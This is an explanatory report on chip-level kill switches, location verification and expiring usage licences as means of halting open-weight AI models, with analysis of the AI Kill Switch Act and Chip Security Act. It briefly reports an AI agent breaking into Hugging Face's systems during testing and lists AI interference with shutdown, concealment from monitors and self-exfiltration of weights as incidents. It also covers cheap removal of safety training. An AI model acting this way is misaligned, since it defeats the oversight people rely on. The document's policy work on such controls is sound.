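# Hardware kill switches in AI chips as a way to shut down open-weight AI models

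## Why shutting down an open-weight model leads to the chips

A hardware kill switch is a mechanism in or on a computer chip that lets someone other than the chip's holder stop it from computing. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips for artificial intelligence (AI) that would work only with a valid authorisation, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Withholding the authorisation would stop the chips and any AI system running on them. The proposal is especially relevant to open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Developers cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it, so the only way to stop it may be to stop the machine it runs on.

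### Weights and the machines that run them

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. During training, the developer's computers start with roughly random weights and adjust them slightly whenever a prediction is off, until the predictions are good. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips and months of work. But the resulting files fit on a few ordinary disk drives at most, and copying them costs almost nothing.

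Running the finished model is called inference. The user's question is converted to numbers, which the chip combines with the weights through billions of multiplications and additions to produce one small piece of text. The chip then repeats the process for the next piece. Most of this work happens on AI accelerators, chips that do many of these calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). An ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic, though far more slowly, so the weights aren't tied to one kind of chip.

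A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can post the weights on a public site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download, alter and run them. Open release has benefits, such as private use on one's own machine and independent auditing. It also means that only the people running a downloaded copy can turn that copy off, and the developer cannot.

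### What a developer can switch off

Users of a hosted model send text over the internet and get text back, without access to the weights. The developer can close an account, limit the number of requests, or shut the interface to everyone. It can also stop the program on the servers or, as a last resort, switch the servers off.

Even this takes some work, because strong systems run across many computers and, as Axios puts it, there is no single plug to pull. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wants fully automatic shutdown for severe failures of its agents (AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions). For now, its software monitors the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

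In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted only foreign nationals, but the models' American developer, Anthropic, had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users. Later that month the department lifted the controls and Anthropic restored access (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

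If Anthropic had published those weights a month earlier, it could have shut down only its own service. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list what a host can do after release, which includes monitoring and limiting use, revoking access, updating the safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. The developer can do none of these things to a downloaded copy. It has no account to close and receives no requests it could refuse. Toh and Jain want to keep the most capable models off public download, so they have a reason to stress this loss of control, but the loss is hard to dispute whatever one thinks of the policy. The program and the server running the copy can still be stopped, but they belong to someone else.

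Taking down the download page stops only people who have not yet downloaded the files and cannot find them elsewhere. People who have the files re-upload them, often after changing them. They fine-tune a model (train it a little further on examples of their own), merge it with others, or quantise it (store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware). Public repositories host millions of models, and Toh and Jain note that a substantial share of them descend from comparatively few base releases. An official trying to shut down one model would soon have to deal with many variants, most of which the original developer has never seen.

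A developer could try to build the stop into the model before release, but the holder may be able to remove it. If the developer writes an expiry date into the program that reads the weights, the holder can delete the check, since the program is on the holder's machine. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests can also be undone. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. That was an older model, and developers may find more durable methods, but anyone who can change the weights can still change a safeguard that consists of weights.

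### The AI Kill Switch Act

The best-known American bill on shutting down AI, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), shows the limits of what a developer can shut down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test.

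The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to an AI system whose training and development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company, counting its affiliates, must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from that system in the previous calendar year. It must operate the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. An entity that runs or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

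Companies within these limits would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment and could include milder steps, such as slowing a system or disabling one of its capabilities. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Outside structured testing, the term covers interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

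After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that such an incident has occurred, DHS could order the company to take any of the actions above. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if DHS did not answer within five days. The company would have 60 days to appeal to a federal court. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

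The bill has made little progress. PRIA's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists twelve cosponsors by October 2026, two of them Republicans, and no roll-call votes. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. He may have a better chance of passing it then, because his party will control the House and he will hold the party's fourth-ranking post there.

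The Act mentions model weights in three places, none of which concerns recovering released copies. When DHS updates the definitions of who and what the law covers, it must consider how a developer makes its weights available. A company under an emergency order must preserve its weights, presumably as evidence. A system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights counts as a loss of control. In an article his office republished, Rep. Ted Lieu said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, but he did not rule out including them later.

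That is right for downloaded copies, but the Act's wording is a little broader than the remark suggests, because it does not exempt open weights as such. A large cloud company that hosted somebody else's open-weight model and earned $500 million a year from it would seem to meet every condition, and DHS could then order it to stop. The order would end that company's service but would not affect a copy on another firm's own machine, because that firm probably earns too little to fall under the Act. The Act also explicitly exempts hobbyists and universities.

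If DHS used its power over the definitions to cover every developer of open-weight models, those developers would have to be able to stop inference on copies held by other people. They could not do this, even under a penalty of $20 million a day, because they have no list of who holds the copies and no connection to the holders' machines. They could comply only by not publishing the weights. The rule would therefore limit future releases but would not affect models that are already public.

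Other proposals in Congress also apply to developers. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a measure that would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, according to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier developer's work on a model, or the model's deployment, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Both depend on the developer still controlling the model.

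### From the copy to the chip

A government could instead order the holder of the copy to shut it down. To do so, it must know who the holder is and have either jurisdiction or the holder's cooperation. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) observes that even the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers only a handful of large, well-known companies, would rely on their cooperation. The holder of a downloaded copy may be the party the government wants to stop, such as a criminal group or a foreign army.

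Court orders to cloud companies would work against holders of the weights who rent their computers. These orders require no special chip, only a provider that knows what its customers are running and a court with jurisdiction over that provider. Holders who own their machines are harder to stop. Cutting their internet connection may limit what an agent can do to the outside world, but inference can continue because the weights are already on the disk. Cutting their electricity does end inference, if someone can find the building and is allowed to act there.

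The remaining option is to control the chips, which is appealing because they exist in limited numbers and start out in known hands. Anyone can copy a file of weights, but an accelerator has to be manufactured and sold, and the manufacturer can build in a kill switch before the sale.

People who discuss "kill switches" in chips often run together three different abilities:

- **Knowing where a chip is.** Location verification does this, usually by timing the chip's signed replies to servers at known places. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that lawmakers were considering provisions of the Chip Security Act, a bill on location checks, for the year-end defence bill. A government that learns that a chip has turned up in the wrong country has information. The chip is still running.
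- **Requiring permission to use it.** A usage licence is a signed permission with an expiry date, without which the chip stops or slows down. The party whose keys sign the licences is the authoriser. The scheme works as a dead-man's switch: the authoriser sends no "off" signal and simply does not renew, so the holder gains nothing by blocking messages.
- **Disabling it.** Something in the chip or its low-level software has to do the actual stopping, whether on a direct command or because a licence has run out. If this part is weak, the licence is only paper.

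Under the definition at the start, a licence with a working means of disabling the chip counts as a kill switch, but location verification alone does not. The abilities can work together. For example, an authoriser might renew a licence only if the chip's location has been verified. But evidence that one ability works is not evidence that the others do, and a law requiring location checks would not give anyone the power to turn a chip off.

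### The claim in five premises

The claim under test is that mechanisms of this kind could halt an open-weight model after its release. "Halt" can mean ending every copy everywhere, or it can mean ending large-scale use, such as thousands of agents working at once, while a few slow copies survive on somebody's desk. The second is much the easier to achieve and might be enough for some dangers. On either reading the claim needs all of the following:

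1. **A chip can be made to stop without its holder's consent.** This is a question of engineering: whether there is a circuit or a piece of firmware, the low-level software stored on the chip or its board, that does the job reliably.
2. **The lock holds against that holder.** The holder has the chip on a bench, with as much time and equipment as money can buy. Versions of the authorisation technology already exist, as Axios reports, but the Center for a New American Security itself thinks that they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them.
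3. **It can stop the intended model at a bearable cost.** A chip that runs a dangerous model today may run a hospital's software tomorrow, or the same afternoon. Anthropic had to cut off everyone in June because it could not tell its users apart, and a switch that cannot tell computations apart has a similar trouble on a larger scale.
4. **Enough of the hardware able to run the model carries it.** Chips sold before the lock existed do not have it, and a foreign manufacturer may never add it. The Center's own proposal depends on coordination among countries, so that all cutting-edge AI chips have the mechanism. How much is "enough" depends on how little hardware the model needs.
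5. **Whoever holds the keys will use them when needed and not otherwise.** Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the AI Kill Switch Act at once against a cyber intrusion, and far likelier that it would use the law wrongly, as he told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He was speaking of orders to companies, but keys to chips raise both worries again. They also pull against each other, because each extra person who must agree before a shutdown makes abuse harder and a timely shutdown harder too.

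## Location verification: what it shows and what it cannot stop

Location verification is closer to wide use than the other chip mechanisms under discussion. Nvidia now requires it of some foreign customers, and Congress may soon require some form of it for exported chips.

### How a chip proves that it is nearby

A chip could use GPS to find and report its position, but the holder can feed it false signals. Faking GPS can cost as little as $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne's 2024 review of the options, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Satellite signals may also fail to reach the inside of a data centre. A chip could instead report the mobile masts and wifi routers around it, but it would usually need an antenna to do so, and the holder could manipulate this information too.

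Brass and Aarne therefore favour timing, which works like this:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, picks a fresh random number (a nonce), sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks that the signature belongs to the chip in question.
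4. The regulator converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion is one line of arithmetic:

distance ≤ speed × time / 2

The time is divided by two because the message travels out and back. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km in optical fibre. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km away. If the whole route is fibre, the limit falls to 1,000 km. A cautious regulator would use the larger number, because radio links between towers carry signals at nearly the speed of light in empty space.

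The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because routers delay messages, cables take indirect routes, and the chip needs a moment to sign. Each millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the limit. With several landmarks, the regulator can draw several circles on the map, and the chip must be in the area where they overlap. Even so, IAPS estimates the precision of such methods at between 10 and 1,000 km. A circle with a radius of 100 km is about as large as Belgium, so the check can often identify the country a chip is in but not the building.

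### Why the holder can fake distance but not closeness

A chip's holder can make it look farther from the landmark by delaying the reply. Making it look nearer is much harder, because the chip cannot sign the random number before receiving it and no signal travels faster than light. Putting a relay next to the landmark doesn't help, because the relay would have to send the number to the distant chip and wait for the signature, and the landmark's measured time would include that round trip.

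This makes the check good at confirming that a chip is in a permitted area but poor at finding one that is not. If a landmark in Tokyo gets a valid reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km of Tokyo, which rules out China. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 km, and the chip could be in Shanghai, or in Osaka on a slow connection. In that case, or if the chip never replies, the regulator knows only that the check has not confirmed the chip's location.

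IAPS makes a similar distinction. It considers location verification nearly ready for the narrow task of showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country, and probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. Finding a chip with no prior idea of its location still has unsolved problems. For example, a regulator estimating where the chip is has to assume how fast messages normally travel, and the chip's holder can exploit that assumption.

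*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an essay on the same method, considers a time limit of 6 milliseconds, in which light could travel 900 km and back. The essay assumes that ordinary internet traffic takes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times as long as light needs in fibre. At that speed, an honest chip would have to be within 100 km of the landmark to answer in time, so the regulator needs trusted servers close to every large data centre. An answer within 6 milliseconds doesn't prove that a chip is within 100 km, however, because a holder with a direct fibre line could answer just as quickly from 600 km away. IAPS warns that this could be done with "dark fibre", spare cable that avoids the usual congestion and detours. The speed of light still guarantees that the chip is within 900 km, but that limit is so loose that it may not distinguish between neighbouring countries.

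These timing checks also work only if the key stays in the chip, because the landmark times whatever device holds the key. Someone who extracts the key from a smuggled accelerator could load it into a cheap computer near the landmark, and that computer would return correct signatures on time while the accelerator ran on another continent. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, treat this as a real weakness, because an adversary with physical access may be able to get the key. They propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A regulator would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips, some of whose owners would be trying to fool the test.

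### Cost and feasibility

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only location verification scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later, higher IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which assumes 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. If the scheme covered 100,000 chips, that would be $25 to $125 per chip per year, so cost is not a strong objection.

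The time needed is less certain. Changes to a chip's architecture typically take two or three years. But James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary key. In that case a firmware update might be enough, and IAPS thinks the work could take as little as six months.

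The industry has been more sceptical in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the requirements, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster has an interest in the requirements appearing feasible, Nvidia never put the remark in writing, and it did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Still, the company has since begun to require location checks of some customers, which is strong evidence that they are feasible.

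IAPS expects timing checks to deter most would-be cheats, but says adversaries with moderate or advanced technical skill could still manipulate them. It recommends combining the checks with a central register of who owns each chip and where it should be. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) find timing checks more cost-effective than physical inspections, according to a summary of their work on CSET's *Export Controls* page. They think the best system would combine the checks with a small number of inspections.

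### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia runs the largest location scheme in operation. By December 2025 the company had built software that could indicate which country a chip was running in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Customers would choose whether to install it as an update, and it relied on the GPU's confidential-computing features, which protect data from other software on the same machine. Nvidia released the tool as Fleet Intelligence and presented it mainly as a way for customers to monitor the health and performance of their GPUs across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

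Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026, when it said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, which by then covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Huang, its chief executive, was due to answer questions in Congress shortly afterwards about how Nvidia's chips had reached China. The tool verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check whether the chips are still there.

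This is a considerable change for Nvidia, which had insisted that "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Fleet Intelligence is not secret, since the customer installs it, but this also limits what it can catch. A smuggler has no reason to install the software, and a provider that has agreed to use it presumably expects to pass. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a provider that refuses or fails. Nvidia could stop selling to that provider, which would matter if the provider wanted the next generation of chips, but the chips it already has would keep working.

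These accounts describe Fleet Intelligence as a reporting tool, and none describes a way to stop a GPU with it. Calling it "read-only" would be a slightly stronger claim, because it would mean the software cannot send the chip any command. A customer would need the code or an independent audit to be sure of that.

### The Chip Security Act

Fleet Intelligence depends on company policy, which the company can change, but the Chip Security Act would require location checks by law. Its first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every chip it covered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, supporters cited a House select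 committee's finding that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips for its model.

The text had become much looser by June, when one of the sponsors, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible mechanisms and a year to issue a final rule. After that, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether they have been illegally diverted. This could be a timing check, but the exporter could also rely on periodic on-site inspections, or on regular statements from an American-headquartered company that controls the chips and can account for all of them.

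The amendment covers only data-centre products that go to or move within a foreign country. It excludes ordinary processors and every chip inside the United States, and it does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and foreign chips outside the rule were plentiful enough to undermine it.

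Two powers in the amendment would help anyone trying to find chips. The department could keep a record of the location and current user of each exported product, which is close to the register that IAPS recommends. It could also require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. This suits timing checks, because a failure to confirm is often the only evidence the regulator gets from them.

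The Act was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The House had passed its defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version already included the Chip Security Act. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader who is expected to become Speaker in January, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final text. The Trump administration had discussed them with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. In the week of Nvidia's announcement, several members were still trying to attach the chip proposals to the defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If the House and Senate leave the Act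 out of their final agreement, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### Does tracking amount to a kill switch?

Nvidia objects to kill switches because it says attackers will eventually find any secret way into a chip. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", the company said in August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This is a serious argument against a remote off switch but a weaker one against a location check. An attacker who took over a landmark would learn where chips were but could not turn them off. Still, new firmware can contain new flaws, and customers may have good reasons to keep their machines' locations private.

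Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that it rules out kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, states that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. The clause in the June text is narrower. It says that nothing in the section may be construed to "direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip work only inside a set area). This means the Act would not oblige the Secretary to require a kill switch, but the clause does not forbid the Secretary to require one, as wording such as "the Secretary may not require" would.

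This matters because another part of the text lets the Secretary add requirements later. Within two years, the department must start assessing possible enhancements to the first mechanisms, and the Secretary "may" then require those that seem appropriate. The assessment must examine ways to prevent tampering and may also cover other methods against unauthorised use. A future Secretary could argue that a kill switch is such a method. Opponents would reply that Congress named kill switches because it did not want them, and that the enhancements' listed aims mostly concern detecting diversion. The opponents probably have the better reading of what Congress intends, but the wording also allows the other.

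The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* had already warned that the bill's follow-up assessment would consider mechanisms that inspect a chip's workload or change how it functions, by slowing it down or through a kill switch. The warning fits the June text less well, because that text mentions neither workloads nor deliberate slowdowns. But the worry that location checks will lead to stronger controls applies however the bill is worded, because some supporters of the checks openly hope for those controls. IAPS lists "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location nobody can verify, as one way regulators could use location data. It compares this to printer cartridges that work only in the region where they were sold.

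In 2025, before the Chip Security Act took its present form, Foster planned both to track chips and to keep unlicensed ones from booting, according to Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. The Act contains only the tracking. He now intends to propose a separate law next year under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). It is therefore reasonable to see the Act as a possible first step towards a kill switch, though it is not one itself. A licensing scheme could use the same key in the chip and the same network of landmarks.

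### What location data add to a shutdown

Location data are mainly useful as a lead for someone trying to stop an open-weight model. Suppose a criminal group runs thousands of copies of a model on 500 diverted accelerators. The group would probably block the location checks, so investigators could not use them to see where the chips are now. But the record would show that 500 chips sold to one company had responded from Malaysia until March and then all stopped responding. That could alert investigators to missing chips they might not otherwise know about. They could visit the company, ask where the chips went, and perhaps trace them to a building where the local police can cut the power.

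That process can fail at several points. The last known location may be months old, and the local government has to be willing to help. If the chips are in a country that wants the model to run, its police will not raid the data centre, even if American officials know exactly where it is. Even where everyone cooperates, an inspection takes days or weeks, which is slow for stopping an AI agent that is already attacking computer systems.

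A more basic limit is that a chip's location does not reveal what program it is running. A dangerous model can run on accelerators that are where they should be, in Virginia or Frankfurt, and pass every check. The user may be in another country. The Standard reports that some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying chips, and those data centres would pass a timing check. The Chip Security Act was written to keep American chips out of certain countries, and location is the right thing to measure for that purpose. Someone who wants to halt a model needs to know which chips are running it, and location is at best a rough clue to that.

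Finally, the holder can refuse to take part. Inference doesn't need the internet, so the holder can unplug the network cable and keep running the model. The missing replies may arouse suspicion, but they would not slow the chip down unless it also needed a usage licence and the authoriser required a valid location check to renew it.

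## Usage licences that expire, and how firmware could enforce them

A holder who unplugs a chip from the network escapes location checks, and would also escape an "off" command. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to send such a command to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. A usage licence avoids this problem by working as a dead-man's switch. The chip stops working when the licence expires, so the authoriser only has to stop renewing it.

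Licences would help where location data fall short. Suppose again that a criminal group runs an open-weight model on 500 diverted accelerators, and investigators can't find the building. The authoriser could still refuse to renew the chips' licences, provided it had their identity numbers, which the manufacturer should have, and good reason to think that these are the chips that went missing. The group would then have to break the lock or obtain licences under false pretences, for example through a front company that claims the chips are still in its data centre.

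### The licence cycle

Petrie's 2025 paper describes a cycle that a chip would repeat throughout its life:

1. **Request.** This time the chip generates the nonce, and its owner passes it to the authoriser.
2. **Decision.** The authoriser decides whether this chip should keep running. It could ask who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for.
3. **Signature.** If the answer is yes, the authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
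4. **Check.** The owner gives the licence to the chip, which checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so the owner gains nothing by reading it.
5. **Allowance.** The chip adds a set amount of work to a counter, and the counter falls as the chip computes.
6. **Expiry.** When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

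The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice, because each request contains a different number and an old licence won't match it. In this version the counter also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so an owner can't save up an allowance by switching the chip off.

The chip itself can stay offline, because the owner could copy its licence request onto a memory stick, send it from another computer and carry the licence back. This is why researchers usually call the scheme "offline licensing".

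The allowance is set as an amount of work rather than a date, because a date would require a clock that the owner could not set back. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives an example licence that permits 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-centre GPU, would use that up in just under seven days.

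### A lock made of firmware

In a 2024 paper, Petrie aims for the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver quickly, ideally as a firmware update to chips already in use. The design replaces the nonce with a serial number. Each licence states its serial number, the chip it is for and the number of cycles it permits. When the chip starts up, the firmware looks for a stored licence and checks that it names the right chip, has a higher serial number than any licence used before, permits a sensible number of cycles and has a genuine signature. If the licence passes, the firmware records its serial number as used and lets the chip work. If the firmware finds no valid licence, it reports an error and prevents the chip from computing.

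The owner could get round this easily on a chip that lacked any of three security features:

- **Firmware verification.** The chip starts only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Without this, the owner could load a version that never asks for a licence.
- **Protection against rollback.** Firmware from before the scheme also has a genuine signature, and it contains no licence check. The chip must therefore store a minimum version number that can only go up, and refuse anything older.
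- **Secure non-volatile memory.** This is memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't rewrite. It holds the chip's identity and the record of used licences. An owner who could erase that record could use one licence for ever.

Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator found in many data centres, appears to have all three. Nvidia's product brief for one H100 model lists firmware verification and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip also has secure memory, since it must store its minimum firmware version number somewhere. The inference is reasonable, but it is based on a sales document, not a test of the chip, and the brief doesn't list how much of the memory is free.

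The amount of free space limits how short the licences can be. Memory of this kind often consists of microscopic fuses, each of which the chip can burn only once. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, daily licences over five years would need about 1,800. A chip with 60 spare fuses could take one licence a month over the same period. Nonces avoid this limit because they need no permanent record of past licences. Petrie suggests them for chips without suitable memory, but the system would be more complicated, and the chip would have to request new permission every time it starts.

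Petrie thinks a proof of concept might take three months and a more robust version six, so licensing could reach both new and existing chips within a year. Purpose-built hardware would take two to four years. These estimates are rough because chipmakers don't publish the details needed to refine them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate two to five years for firmware restrictions, but these are more ambitious because they would let a chip perform only approved functions, and the estimate assumes that a hostile state owns the chip. The two estimates are compatible if Petrie's one-year figure covers only a simple on-off lock against a weaker opponent.

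### Meters, throttles and the RAND scheme

A licensing scheme can measure something other than clock cycles, and it can limit a chip without stopping it completely. In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed such a design, made of licences, meters and throttles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence that grants an amount of some resource, a meter that measures how much the chip has used, and a throttle that limits the chip when the grant runs out.

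The meter could count running time, electricity, multiplications or the data that pass between the processor and its memory. Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they approximate time in use well. Memory traffic would track inference more closely, since the chip must read the model's weights again for each new piece of text. A chip with several meters could also compare them. If the electricity meter recorded heavy use during a week when the cycle counter recorded little, somebody would probably have tampered with the counter, and the chip could cancel its remaining allowance.

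When the licence runs out, the throttle could shut the chip down or leave it running at reduced capacity. If each chip ran at 1% of its normal speed, the criminal group's 500 accelerators would do the work of five. That would end large-scale use of the model, though some copies could still run. But a state with 100,000 throttled chips would still have the equivalent of 1,000 normal ones, so a complete shutdown is better against such an opponent. Reduced capacity makes more sense where mistakes are the main worry, because an honest owner whose licence lapsed could still save work and find out what had gone wrong.

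Chips that check licences are already on the market. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Intel On Demand, through which customers pay to unlock extra functions on some Intel server processors. Before the service launched, the hardware news site TechPowerUp reported that these functions included a security feature and a data analysis accelerator, and that customers could buy some of them through a one-time activation.

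Intel's licensing scheme is good evidence that a manufacturer can sell chips with locked functions and license them afterwards. It is weaker evidence that a kill switch would work. Intel's customers already have a working processor, so they lose only an optional feature if the licensing fails. A one-time activation also never has to be renewed, unlike an expiring licence. And a criminal group with diverted accelerators has a strong motive to attack the lock, whereas a customer who doesn't want to pay Intel can buy a different processor.

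### How well would a firmware lock hold?

Petrie concedes that a lock delivered only as firmware would be open to physical attack. The firmware relies on circuits, including the ones that measure use and stop the chip, that were not designed to resist tampering by the chip's owner, so someone with physical access might interfere with them directly. Petrie argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and delicate work on each chip, which would make them hard to repeat reliably across thousands of accelerators. But a group that wanted to run a few copies of a model might need to unlock only a handful of chips.

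Other failures would spread more easily. If the manufacturer signed firmware with a flawed licence check, owners could exploit the flaw on every chip that still accepted that version. The manufacturer could publish a fix, but owners who wanted to keep using the flaw would not install it. A thief who obtained the manufacturer's signing key, or an employee with access to it, could sign firmware with no licence check, and every chip that trusted the key would accept it. Petrie recommends outside auditors and rewards for researchers who report flaws, which would reduce these risks but not remove them.

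Nvidia used firmware to restrict cryptocurrency mining on some of its consumer graphics cards in 2021, but users had defeated the restriction by 2022, which is a discouraging precedent for licence enforcement. A licence check would be simpler in one respect, because it only has to establish whether the chip has permission to run, whereas the mining limit had to detect a particular kind of work. Data-centre chips may also have better protection than gaming cards. But a government or criminal group that wanted thousands of unlocked accelerators would have a larger budget and more to gain than the people who broke the mining limit, who stood to gain only somewhat more profitable graphics cards.

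Scher and Thiergart think firmware restrictions are especially hard to make robust when they aren't tied to licences that expire. At each renewal, the authoriser can demand proof that the chip runs the latest firmware, and can refuse the licence if it doesn't. The proof would be an attestation, a statement about the chip's own state that the chip signs with its private key. This would keep ordinary owners up to date, but it wouldn't affect a holder who had already broken the lock and no longer needed licences. Building the lock into the circuits of new chips, as Petrie proposed in 2025, would be sturdier.

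### Could an owner be made to install it?

Only the manufacturer can write the update, because the chip rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature. Nvidia makes most of the AI accelerators in data centres, and it opposes kill switches. Petrie thinks Nvidia might agree if governments let it sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) similarly recommended that the Commerce Department use conditional export licences to give companies a commercial reason to develop such features. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, lists offline licensing as one way to enforce limits on where an exported chip goes and who uses it.

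Licensing would be straightforward to add to new chips. The manufacturer could load the licensing firmware in the factory and raise the minimum version number before the sale, so the customer would never have a chip that accepted the old firmware.

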